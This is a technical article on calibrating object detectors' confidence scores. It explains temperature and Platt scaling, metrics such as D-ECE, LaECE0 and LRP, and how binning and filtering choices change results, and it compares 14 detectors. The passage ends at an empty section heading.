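# Calibration of confidence scores in large object detectors and the transfer of temperature scaling

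## What a detector's confidence score means

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image. For each object it outputs a box, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars and medical imaging systems use detectors, and their software often has to use the score to decide whether to brake or call in a human. The score therefore needs a definite meaning, and the usual requirement is that it be calibrated. For example, about 80% of the boxes that a detector scores at 0.8 should be correct.

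Many accurate detectors are poorly calibrated. The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides a trained detector's raw outputs by one fitted number without changing the detector itself. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Detectors differ from classifiers in ways that matter for calibration, mostly in the steps between the image and the score.

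### From a street image to a list of boxes

Suppose a camera takes a street photograph with two cars in it, and the picture goes into Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector that still serves as a standard baseline. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, set out its steps. A first network proposes regions of the image that may contain an object. For each region, a second network outputs a corrected box and one logit per class, with one more for "background". A logit is an unbounded number, and a function called softmax turns the whole set into scores that add up to 1:

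score of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

Many other detectors instead put each class's logit through a sigmoid, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. The scores of different classes need not sum to 1. In both designs, a box's confidence score is normally its highest object-class score.

At this stage the photograph has 1,000 candidate boxes for two cars. The software discards those that score below a low threshold, then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left until it has gone through them all. Whoever deploys the detector still has to choose an operating threshold, below which detections do not count, ideally leaving two boxes. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*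 (2025) gives 0.5 as an example of such a threshold.

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) removed several of these steps in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. Their detector, DETR, uses a transformer, a type of network in which information from any part of the image can affect any prediction. It has 100 prediction slots, each of which outputs a box and a softmax over the classes plus "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one slot, and the loss pushes every other slot towards "no object", which eliminates most duplicates. Applying non-maximum suppression to the final outputs slightly reduced accuracy because it deleted some correct boxes.

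Later members of the DETR family output more boxes, which users trim by convention. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) give examples in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*. Published code keeps the top 100 of 300 boxes for Deformable DETR and the top 300 of 900 for DINO, the official DETR demo uses a confidence threshold of 0.7, and calibration studies have often used 0.3. The same trained network can therefore produce quite different final lists, depending on the rule used to trim them.

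### What counts as a correct box

A predicted box almost never matches the annotator's box exactly, so the test for correctness has to allow some error. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The most common cut-off is 0.5, which allows a clearly visible error. For example, a box of exactly the right size has an IoU of 0.5 when it is a third of its width too far to the left.

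An evaluation program typically goes through a detector's detections from the highest score down and tries to match each one to an unmatched labelled object of the same class. If the IoU reaches the required value, the detection is a true positive. Otherwise it is a false positive. A second box on a car that already has a match is also a false positive. A labelled object that ends up without a match is a false negative, or miss.

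*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) shows a street image in which Deformable DETR has detected two cars. The left box has an IoU of 0.74 with its car, and the right box has an IoU of 0.48. If the required IoU is 0.5, the right box is a false positive, even though it roughly locates a real car. If the requirement is 0.4, both boxes are correct, with no change in their scores. The probability that a box is correct therefore always depends on the chosen IoU threshold, and a detector whose scores are calibrated at 0.5 will generally be overconfident at 0.75.

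### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration for classifiers with an example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, carried the definition over to detectors by replacing accuracy with precision, the share of detections that are true positives. In its simplest form the condition is

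P(true positive | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Their stricter version also requires the equation to hold for every class, box position and box size. A detector is overconfident where its scores exceed its precision and underconfident where they fall below it. The same detector can be overconfident on pedestrians and underconfident on buses, for example.

A reliability diagram groups detections into bins by score, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and plots each bin's precision against its mean score. The points lie on the diagonal if the detector is calibrated and below it if the detector is overconfident. If 200 detections score between 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.85, and 120 of them are true positives, the bin's precision is 0.60 and its point lies 0.25 below the diagonal. The plain diagram does not show how many detections each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn,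 so a large gap may be based on only a few detections.

Kuzucu and colleagues drew such a diagram for UP-DETR, an overconfident DETR variant, with mean IoU in place of precision. Their error measure averages the gaps over bins and classes, and correction reduced UP-DETR's error from 34.4% to 8.2%.

### Why a score that ranks boxes need not be a probability

Benchmarks measure detectors by average precision (AP). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall (the share of labelled objects that the detector finds) as the threshold varies across all scores. It depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score, which turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, changes calibration considerably but leaves AP the same.

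DETR is an example of a detector whose scores are used for ranking. When a slot's top class was "no object", Carion and colleagues replaced it with the second-best class and reported that class's score. This raised AP by 2 points compared with discarding those slots, but it also added many boxes to the output for which "no object" had the highest softmax probability.

Detectors are often miscalibrated even though their training loss, unlike AP, usually contains a negative log-likelihood, whose expected value is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities. One reason is overfitting. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer image classifier whose test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which its log-likelihood on the same test data got worse, so its probabilities became less trustworthy even as its accuracy improved.

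The other reason is that detector losses are rarely plain log-likelihoods. Most DETR slots are empty, so the loss down-weights the "no object" term by a factor of 10 to stop it from swamping everything else. Park and colleagues worked out what this does in an image with one object. If a slot has probability P of being the one that training pairs with the object, the loss is lowest when the slot's total score for all object classes is

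P / (P + w(1 − P)), with w = 0.1.

A slot with P = 0.5 then gets a score of 0.91, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a P of 0.09. The weighting adds log(1/w), about 2.3, to the logit, log(P/(1 − P)). This is an idealised calculation, and Park and colleagues expect P to be close to 0 or 1 for most slots, where the distortion is smaller. Even so, a detector that minimises its training loss perfectly can still be overconfident.

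### Where detectors depart from classifiers

A classifier gives one prediction per image, so a calibration study of classifiers counts images. A detector can give hundreds of predictions per image, so the natural unit is the detection, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains. Crowded images therefore count more than sparse ones, and the result depends on which boxes are kept after filtering. Park and colleagues found that DETR models tend to give one box per object a calibrated score and the rest scores close to zero, even when those boxes also locate the object accurately. A low "person" score in a street scene might therefore belong to a picture of a person on a billboard, where doubt is appropriate, or to a spare box on a real pedestrian, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

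A box can also have the right class but be badly placed, like the right-hand car, whose IoU is 0.48. The score comes from class logits and doesn't necessarily reflect how well the box fits. Küppers and colleagues found that miscalibration also varies with the box's position in the image. The calibration error of R-FCN, an older convolutional detector, grew towards the edges on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs. This matters in traffic because a pedestrian stepping into the road tends to appear at the edge first.

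Objects that a detector misses have no score. Co-DETR, the best-calibrated detector in the comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, found 77.3% of the labelled objects at its operating thresholds, with a precision of 89.9%. The other 22.7% of objects had no matching box in the final list, so rescaling the scores in that list gives no information about them. Küppers and colleagues calibrate against precision because calibrating against recall would require scores for objects that the detector never reported.

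For a driving system, whether a stretch of road is empty may well matter more than whether a given box is right. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that ordinary detectors output no probability that a region is empty, so there is nothing to recalibrate. The paper also tries using confidence scores as a substitute. For test regions of one fixed size, Platt scaling (a close relative of temperature scaling) cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002. For regions of other sizes, the error was about as high as without calibration.

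### Three post-hoc calibrators

A post-hoc calibrator is a function that maps raw scores to calibrated ones. Practitioners fit it after training, on a calibration set of labelled images that they kept out of training. For a score p, write the logit as z = log(p/(1 − p)). The two simplest calibrators are then

temperature scaling: sigmoid(z/T)

Platt scaling: sigmoid(az + b)

where T, a and b are fitted numbers, with T and a positive. For a softmax detector, temperature scaling divides all the class logits by T before the softmax. The third common choice, isotonic regression, fits a non-decreasing step function from raw to calibrated scores, so the data determine its shape.

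With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. Temperatures above 1 move scores towards 0.5 and temperatures below 1 move them away from it, but a score of exactly 0.5 stays the same at any temperature. Platt scaling can move a score of 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, it changes 0.9 to 0.52 and 0.1 to 0.11. In the DETR calculation above, the loss moved every logit up by 2.3. Platt scaling can undo that exactly, with a = 1 and b = −2.3, but temperature scaling can't. Both methods preserve the order of the scores they rescale.

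Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in 2017, after finding that the deep image and document classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated. On a 110-layer network that sorts small images into 100 classes, a single fitted temperature cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.53% to 1.26%. Temperature scaling also gave better calibration than more flexible methods on most of their image benchmarks.

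### Large detectors and two questions about transfer

Here, "large detector" loosely covers DETR and its transformer descendants; detectors with very large pretrained backbones (the part of the network that turns the image into features), such as Co-DETR and EVA; and text-prompted, or open-vocabulary, detectors such as Grounding DINO, which find whatever a text query names. Parameter count does not define the category, since the basic DETR has 41 million parameters and a standard Faster R-CNN has 42 million.

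A model's size alone does not determine how well calibrated it is. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that calibration got worse as classifiers grew deeper and wider. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that newer classifiers, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the differences.

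A text-prompted detector's score also depends on the wording of the query. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of plant detection, the same object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. Scores are not directly comparable between models either. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tuned thresholds on a common benchmark and found that the best value was 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World.

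One question about the transfer of temperature scaling is whether a method made for classifiers suits detectors at all. Küppers and colleagues thought classifier methods were easy to apply to detectors, and criticised them mainly for ignoring the position and size of the box. Huseljic and colleagues were more sceptical, citing the unknown number of objects, the joint prediction of box and class, and heuristics such as non-maximum suppression. Kuzucu and colleagues objected to the formula, because earlier work commonly treats a detection's score as a yes-or-no probability, and the accepted method for such probabilities is Platt scaling, which fits a shift as well as a scale.

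Another question is whether a fitted temperature still works after the data or model changes, such as from clear weather to fog or from one detector to its successor. Guo and colleagues assumed that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection in new domains, makes the same point about the data used for fitting. It adds that miscalibration under a shift can go in either direction and can vary by class, object size and image region. A single temperature will not correct both errors if fog makes a detector overconfident about distant cars and underconfident about near ones.

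Kuzucu and colleagues noticed that several earlier studies had fitted temperature scaling on images from one dataset and tested it on another. A poor result in such a study could come from the method or from the change of dataset, and readers can't tell which from the study alone.

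## Measuring whether a detector is calibrated

A reliability diagram shows which of a detector's confidence scores are miscalibrated, but two detectors are hard to rank from their diagrams. Researchers therefore reduce the diagram to one number, a calibration error. They use several such measures, which can give different results for the same detector because each is based on a different interpretation of the score.

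In an invented example, a detector that detects only cars outputs 100 boxes on a small test set. It gives 40 boxes a score of 0.45, and 26 of them are correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It gives the other 60 a score of 0.85, and 45 are correct at the same threshold. Precision is 0.65 in the first group and 0.75 in the second, so the detector is underconfident by 0.20 about the first group and overconfident by 0.10 about the second.

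### Comparing scores with precision

The most common measure is the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE, which Küppers and colleagues adapted from a measure for classifiers. It takes the gap between score and precision in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of detections in each bin:

D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − precision in bin b|

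Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N is the total. For the invented detector, D-ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.14, or 14 points. Under D-ECE, the score should equal the chance that the box is correct at the chosen IoU threshold. For an uncorrected Faster R-CNN, Küppers and colleagues measured a D-ECE of 19.2 points at a threshold of 0.6 and 32.5 points at 0.75.

In its original form, D-ECE also bins the boxes by position and size. Küppers and colleagues showed why with an artificial detector whose errors grew towards the image edges. When they binned by score only, a correction based on the score alone left an error of 1.1%, while one that also used position left 2.2%. But the second correction was much better when they mapped the error across the image. Most later work still uses the score-only form, including *Cal-DETR* (2023), which proposes a way to train better-calibrated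 DETR models.

### Adding the quality of the box

D-ECE treats a tight box and a loose box alike as long as both pass the IoU threshold. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, objected that two detectors with the same precision can differ a lot in how well they place their boxes. Their localisation-aware error, LaECE, compares the score with precision times the mean IoU of the true positives. For one class it is

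LaECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − precision in bin b × mean IoU of true positives in bin b|

and the final figure is the average over classes. If the true positives in the example have a mean IoU of 0.8 in both groups, the targets are 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The gaps are then 0.07 and 0.25, and LaECE is 17.8 points. The low-scoring group now looks nearly right and the high-scoring group looks much worse, although neither the boxes nor the scores have changed.

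In LaECE, a box that just misses the IoU threshold counts the same as a box on empty road. The right-hand car in the street image from the previous section, with an IoU of 0.48, should get a score of 0 under LaECE at a threshold of 0.5. Kuzucu and colleagues considered this a waste of information and lowered the threshold to zero, so that the score should simply equal the expected IoU:

LaECE0 = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − mean IoU of all detections in bin b|

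This formula also applies to one class, and boxes that match no object have an IoU of 0 in it. If the 29 wrong boxes in the example match nothing, LaECE0 is also 17.8 points. If each of them instead overlaps a car that no other box has found, with an IoU of 0.3, the mean IoUs rise to 0.625 and 0.675 and LaECE0 is 17.5 points.

Kuzucu and colleagues also proposed LaACE0, which drops the bins and takes the absolute difference for each detection i separately:

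LaACE0 = (1/N) × Σ_i |score_i − IoU_i|

Errors in opposite directions can't cancel in LaACE0, so it is never smaller than LaECE0. For example, two boxes that both score 0.5 and have IoUs of 0.3 and 0.7 add nothing to LaECE0 but add an average of 0.2 per box to LaACE0.

LaACE0 is easy to interpret, but it isn't strictly a calibration error, and it can reward overconfidence. Suppose the detector cannot distinguish between ten boxes. Seven have an IoU of 0.8 and three match nothing, so their mean IoU is 0.56. If all ten get a score of 0.56, LaECE0 is zero and LaACE0 is 33.6 points. Raising the score to 0.8 improves LaACE0 to 24 points but worsens LaECE0 to 24. This happens because the median minimises the average absolute error, while calibration concerns the mean. The two measures can also rank real detectors differently. Kuzucu and colleagues found that, before any correction, EVA had a worse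 LaECE0 than Co-DETR (17.4 against 10.8) but a better LaACE0 (21.2 against 23.0).

The table gives their results for the uncorrected scores of Deformable DETR, trained and tested on COCO and then on Cityscapes, a set of urban driving scenes.

| Measure | What a score of 0.8 should mean | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | 80% of such boxes are correct | 15.0 | 3.5 |
| LaECE | Precision times mean IoU of true positives is 0.8 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
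| LaECE0 | The mean IoU of such boxes is 0.8 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| LaACE0 | Each such box has an IoU of 0.8 | 27.1 | 26.0 |

The Cityscapes model is close to calibrated by D-ECE but 20 points off by LaECE. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a score that matches precision is too high for precision times IoU unless every correct box has an IoU of 1. But Kuzucu and colleagues also binned the scores differently, using 10 bins over all classes together for D-ECE and 25 bins for each of eight classes for LaECE, on a test set of only 250 images. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from badly placed boxes.

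The right measure depends on how the score will be used. If a program uses the score to decide whether to react to a possible pedestrian, the score should probably match the chance that the pedestrian is real, and D-ECE at a lenient IoU threshold comes closest to measuring this. If a program passes boxes to a tracker, how well the boxes fit the objects may matter more.

### Replacing bins with a kernel

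*Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) puts these definitions into one framework. A "link function" turns a box's IoU into a degree of correctness between 0 and 1, and the score should equal the expected correctness. A link that jumps from 0 to 1 at an IoU of 0.5 gives the definition behind D-ECE, and one that leaves the IoU unchanged gives the definition behind LaECE0. A link can also fall between these two, such as a ramp that rises from 0 at an IoU of 0.5 to 1 at a perfect fit, so that an IoU of 0.75 counts as half correct.

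They also replaced the bins. For each detection, their estimator takes a weighted average of the correctness of all the other detections, with the most weight on those that have similar scores. It compares this average with the detection's own score, and then averages the differences:

error = (1/N) × Σ_i |p_i − Σ_{j≠i} k(p_i, p_j) c_j / Σ_{j≠i} k(p_i, p_j)|

Here p_i is the score of detection i and c_j is the correctness of detection j. The kernel k is largest when its two scores are equal and shrinks as they move apart.

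The kernel estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the true calibration error as the number of detections grows. An estimate that uses fixed bins often doesn't, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out no matter how much data there is. The kernel estimator is also differentiable almost everywhere, so training can minimise it directly.

Someone still has to choose the kernel's width, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a drawback. In the invented example, a kernel so narrow that the two groups don't influence each other gives 14.0 points, the same as D-ECE. One so wide that it weights all 100 detections almost equally gives 18.8 points.

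### Bins, sample size and classes

The number of bins can affect the measured error more than the detector does. If all 100 invented detections go into one bin, their mean score is 0.69 and their precision is 0.71, so D-ECE is 2 points. With ten bins it is 14 points, and with a separate bin for each detection it is 40.1. Kuzucu and colleagues saw the same effect with Deformable DETR on COCO. Its LaECE0 was 12.7 with 25 bins and rose towards its LaACE0 of 27.1 as they increased the number of bins to 12,800. Errors measured with 10 bins are therefore not comparable with errors measured with 25.

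Classifiers have this problem too. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) examined how rankings depend on the binning and concluded that the classifier version of this error can't properly evaluate recent calibration methods. One response is to report several versions of the error, as *h-calibration* (2025) does for classifiers. It reports one version with bins of equal width, one with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and one that corrects for bias. It leaves out the maximum error over all bins because that figure can depend on a single bin with very few predictions.

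Small bins also produce calibration error by chance. Suppose a detector is calibrated and gives 40 independent detections a score of 0.45 and another 60 a score of 0.85. The precision in each bin would still differ from the score, and because D-ECE averages absolute differences, these errors would not cancel, giving an expected D-ECE of about 5 points. Real samples are usually larger, but detections in the same image are not independent, since one patch of glare can cause errors in several boxes at once.

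Chance errors grow quickly when researchers also bin by position and size. Küppers and colleagues used five bins for the score and for each of four box measurements, which makes 3,125 bins, and dropped those with fewer than 8 detections. In a bin with 8 detections and a true precision near 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.14 between score and measured precision. After a correction based only on the score, their Faster R-CNN had a D-ECE of 0.9 with score bins and 5.8 with the full set. Some of this increase is presumably real miscalibration across positions and sizes, but chance must account for some of it.

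Weighting the classes involves a similar trade-off. D-ECE usually pools all classes, so on a driving dataset it mostly reflects the common ones, while LaECE gives each class equal weight. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D detection for driving, averages both measures over classes, with 25 bins, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Huseljic and colleagues warn against averaging each bin across classes before taking the gap. If a detector's scores are 0.2 too high for pedestrians and 0.2 too low for buses, averaging first can cancel the errors.

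Giving every class equal weight makes the average noisier, because some classes have few objects. LVIS has over 1,000 classes, some with only one labelled object in the validation set. Kuzucu and colleagues found that LaECE0 on LVIS stayed at about 17 points after isotonic regression, compared with less than 9 on COCO. They take this as a sign that rare classes need further research, but some of the remaining error may be sampling noise. Their average also leaves out any class for which the detector outputs no boxes, so never detecting bicycles, for example, does not add to a detector's calibration error.

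### Zero error with useless scores

Suppose the invented detector gives all 100 boxes a score of 0.71. Since 71 of them are correct, D-ECE falls from 14 points to zero, but nobody can use the scores to discard the boxes that are more likely to be wrong. Scores of 0.65 for the first group and 0.75 for the second would also give a D-ECE of zero, and would still show which boxes are more likely to be correct. Because D-ECE doesn't distinguish these cases, researchers have to report accuracy alongside calibration.

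The example also shows a weakness in one criticism of D-ECE. Kuzucu and colleagues point out that D-ECE is lowest when every true positive has a score of 1 and every false positive a score of 0, and they correctly object that such scores don't indicate how well a box fits. But ordinary calibrated probabilities also bring D-ECE to zero.

Huseljic and colleagues add two measures that do respond to lost information, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with 1 for a correct box and 0 for a wrong one. It is 0.2255 for the original scores in the example, 0.2059 for the constant 0.71, and 0.2035 for 0.65 and 0.75, so it ranks the three sets of scores correctly. But as *h-calibration* notes, it mixes calibration with the ability to tell right boxes from wrong ones. A detector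 can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated, so the Brier score can usefully supplement a calibration error but can't replace it.

### Which boxes enter the calculation

Calibration error also depends on which boxes the evaluator keeps. In the example, an operating threshold of 0.5 leaves only the 60 boxes with a score of 0.85, and D-ECE drops from 14 points to 10. Without the threshold, if the detector adds 100 boxes with a score of 0 on empty road, D-ECE drops from 14 points to 7 because the added boxes are perfectly calibrated.

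Oksuz and colleagues took the output of real detectors and filled up each image's list of detections with one-pixel boxes that had a score of 0 and could not match any object. LaECE fell as they added more boxes, while AP stayed exactly the same. Something similar happens without deliberate padding. ATSS, a convolutional detector, output an average of 86.4 boxes per image on COCO, where the average image has 7.3 labelled objects.

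Discarding more predictions can also make a detector look better calibrated than it is. Park and colleagues found that calibration errors of this type are lowest when nearly all predictions are discarded, because they don't count objects that the detector misses, while AP is highest when every prediction is kept. They propose an object-level calibration error, which groups the predictions by labelled object. It penalises missed objects and the extra low-scoring boxes that DETR models produce, so it evaluates the network and the filtering rule together.

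Studies commonly make this worse by measuring calibration and accuracy on different sets of boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues found that most compute D-ECE on the boxes that score above 0.30 and AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. A deployed detector would use only one set of boxes, so the two numbers don't describe the same system.

The fixed threshold also favours some detectors over others. Among the five that Kuzucu and colleagues compared, RS R-CNN, a convolutional detector trained with a ranking loss, had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. In their comparison of calibration methods on Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR came first only at 0.30, the threshold that earlier papers had used, and temperature scaling did considerably better at the other thresholds. A result that holds at only one threshold is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

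Using one fixed threshold for every detector doesn't solve the problem. Popordanoska and colleagues computed both calibration and AP on boxes scoring above 0.50. According to Kuzucu and colleagues, RS R-CNN then leads ATSS by about 20 AP points and Deformable DETR by 10, mainly because it gives higher scores and so loses fewer boxes. With a suitable threshold for each detector, RS R-CNN is only slightly more accurate than ATSS and less accurate than Deformable DETR.

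The filtering steps before the threshold also affect calibration. Huseljic and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on COCO images of giraffes and elephants with and without its usual post-processing. The raw network was underconfident about both animals, while the full pipeline was overconfident. The calibration error they measured, which covers every class including "background", was 0.077 without post-processing and 0.140 with it. The network was the same in both cases, so a calibration result describes the whole pipeline.

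### Averaging over IoU thresholds

COCO's standard accuracy figure averages AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Popordanoska and colleagues averaged calibration errors in the same way. Kuzucu and colleagues argue against this because the result can be independent of the confidence score.

Their simplest case has two thresholds, 0.50 and 0.75, and one box with an IoU of 0.60 and a score of p. At 0.50 the box is a true positive, so its error is 1 − p. At 0.75 it is a false positive, so its error is p. The average is

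½ × (1 − p) + ½ × p = 0.5

for every p. The detector can give this box a score of 0.01 or 0.99, and the error stays at 0.5. With all ten thresholds, the same thing happens to the left-hand car in the street image. Its IoU is 0.74, so it is correct at five thresholds and wrong at the other five.

Other boxes get a misleading target. A box with an IoU of 0.62 is correct at three of the ten thresholds and wrong at seven, so its average error is 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p. This is lowest at p = 0, even though the box covers most of a real object.

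Calibration concerns groups of boxes, and the problem affects groups as well as single boxes. If a bin has a precision of 0.75 at the lower IoU threshold and 0.45 at the higher one, every mean score between 0.45 and 0.75 gives an average error of 0.15. The average error doesn't show which of these scores is right, because the two thresholds define different probabilities and one score can't equal both. It is better to report the error at each IoU threshold separately, or to use a measure such as LaECE0 that compares the score with the IoU directly.

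### Choosing the operating threshold with LRP

If each detector needs its own operating threshold, there has to be a rule for choosing it. AP can't provide one, because discarding boxes never improves it. Oksuz and colleagues, and later Kuzucu and colleagues, use the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which combines three kinds of mistake:

LRP = (FP + FN + Σ over true positives of (1 − IoU) / (1 − τ)) / (FP + FN + TP)

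FP, FN and TP are the numbers of false positives, missed objects and true positives, and τ is the IoU threshold. Each false positive and each missed object counts as an error of 1. A true positive's error ranges from 0 for a perfect box to 1 for a box that only just reaches the threshold. A perfect detector has an LRP of 0, and one that finds nothing has an LRP of 1, or 100%.

Suppose the images in the invented example contain 100 cars. The detector finds 71, misses 29 and outputs 29 false positives. With a mean IoU of 0.8 and τ = 0.5, each true positive adds an average of 0.4 to the numerator, so LRP is (29 + 29 + 28.4) / 129 = 67.0%. Keeping all the boxes is better than applying a confidence threshold of 0.5, which would remove 14 false positives but also 26 true positives, raising LRP to (15 + 55 + 18) / 115 = 76.5%.

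Researchers calculate LRP at many thresholds on validation images and keep the threshold with the lowest value, usually for each class separately. If they recalibrate the scores, they have to repeat this, since the old threshold refers to the old scores. On COCO, Oksuz and colleagues found the lowest LRP at a threshold of around 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. At these thresholds, both detectors output about 6 boxes per image, close to the true number of objects. A shared threshold of 0.30 would have suited ATSS but left Faster R-CNN with many excess boxes.

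LRP also splits into parts that are easier to interpret than AP. For Co-DETR after isotonic regression, Kuzucu and colleagues report a mean IoU of 81.2% for the boxes that match an object, along with the precision and the share of objects found that were given in the previous section. The LaACE0 of 19.3 means that the score differs from the box's IoU by 0.193 on average.

LRP also has limits. Its value depends on τ. Deformable DETR's LRP on COCO is 66.3% at τ = 0.5 and 57.3% at τ = 0. LRP also treats a false alarm and a missed object as equally bad, which is unlikely to be right for a car that has to brake for pedestrians, so the threshold with the lowest LRP is not necessarily the safest. And it can fail to penalize useless scores. In the invented example, the constant score of 0.71 gives the same best LRP as the original scores because the best threshold keeps every box in both cases. AP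 would fall by about 2 points if the evaluation program ordered the tied boxes randomly, which is a good reason to report both AP and LRP.

### What a calibration report must state

Two calibration results are comparable only if readers know how the researchers obtained them. A report therefore has to give:

- the test images, and how complete their labels are, since a correct box on an unlabelled object counts as a false positive;
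- the images that the researchers used to fit any calibrator and to choose thresholds;
- every filtering step, including non-maximum suppression, any limit on boxes per image, and the operating threshold with the rule behind it;
- the IoU threshold, with a separate calibration error for each one if there are several;
- the formula of the error, the number and type of bins (or the kernel and its width), whether the figure pools or averages classes, and what happens to classes without detections;
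- the number of detections and a confidence interval, preferably from resampling whole images, because boxes in the same image are not independent;
- AP, and LRP with its three parts, where LRP and the calibration error refer to the same set of boxes;
- a reliability diagram that shows how many detections each bin holds.

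## How raw calibration differs between architectures

Raw scores are a detector's confidence scores before calibration. Most studies report them for only a few detectors and use their own filtering rules and bins, so the results are hard to compare. In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues evaluated 14 detectors on COCO using the same procedure. They chose an operating threshold for each class by LRP and measured the calibration of the remaining boxes, then measured it again after applying isotonic regression fitted on separate COCO images.

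Nine of the 14 detectors use ResNet-50, a medium-sized convolutional backbone. Swin and ViT are transformer backbones. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes directly at every position on a grid, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions first.

| Detector | Type | Backbone | AP | Raw LaECE0 | Raw LaACE0 | LaECE0 after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
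| MoCaE | Co-DETR and EVA combined | – | 65.0 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 7.3 |
| Co-DETR | DETR family | Swin-L | 64.5 | 10.8 | 23.0 | 6.7 |
| Deformable DETR | DETR family | ResNet-50 | 44.1 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 7.7 |
| GLIP | Text-prompted | Swin-T | 55.7 | 13.0 | 25.3 | 7.7 |
| DINO | DETR family | ResNet-50 | 50.4 | 13.6 | 26.9 | 8.9 |
| GFL | One-stage | ResNet-50 | 43.0 | 13.7 | 28.5 | 8.3 |
| Grounding DINO | Text-prompted | Swin-T | 58.3 | 13.8 | 27.5 | 7.7 |
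| VFNet | One-stage | ResNet-50 | 44.8 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 8.3 |
| PAA | One-stage | ResNet-50 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 28.1 | 7.7 |
| EVA | Two-stage | ViT | 64.5 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| ATSS | One-stage | ResNet-50 | 43.1 | 19.1 | 34.0 | 8.5 |
| RS R-CNN | Two-stage | ResNet-50 | 42.4 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 8.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | ResNet-50 | 40.1 | 27.0 | 29.9 | 8.6 |
| UP-DETR | DETR family | ResNet-50 | 42.9 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 8.2 |

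A detector's family is a poor guide to its raw calibration. Deformable DETR and UP-DETR both descend from DETR, share a backbone and differ by only 1.2 AP points, yet they are the best and worst calibrated of the nine ResNet-50 detectors.

Accuracy is a somewhat better guide. Excluding MoCaE, which is a "mixture of calibrated experts" rather than a single architecture, the more accurate detectors tend to have lower raw errors, with a rank correlation of about −0.65. But seven of the ResNet-50 detectors with an AP between 42.4 and 44.8 have errors ranging from 12.7 to 34.4. Co-DETR and EVA have the same AP, but EVA's LaECE0 is 6.6 points higher, even though its backbone is much larger, with about a billion parameters.

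Isotonic regression removes most of these differences, shrinking the gap between the best and worst detector from 23.8 points to 2.2 while changing LRP by at most 0.1. UP-DETR is 20.8 points worse than DINO before the correction and slightly better after it. The architectures therefore differ mainly in how they scale their scores, which is easy to correct with labelled images from the right source. Some of the remaining 7 to 9 points of calibration error is presumably sampling noise.

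The gap between the raw LaECE0 and LaACE0 hints at the direction of the errors. UP-DETR's two values are almost equal, which can only happen if nearly all the errors within a bin have the same sign. Scores near 1 produce such errors because they are too high both for a well-placed box with an IoU of 0.8 and for a box on empty road. A score of 0.4 is too low for the first box and too high for the second, so the errors partly cancel in LaECE0. ATSS fits this pattern, with an LaECE0 of 19.1 and an LaACE0 of 34.0. EVA's two values are fairly close, which suggests that it is overconfident, like Faster R-CNN.

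### DETR against Faster R-CNN

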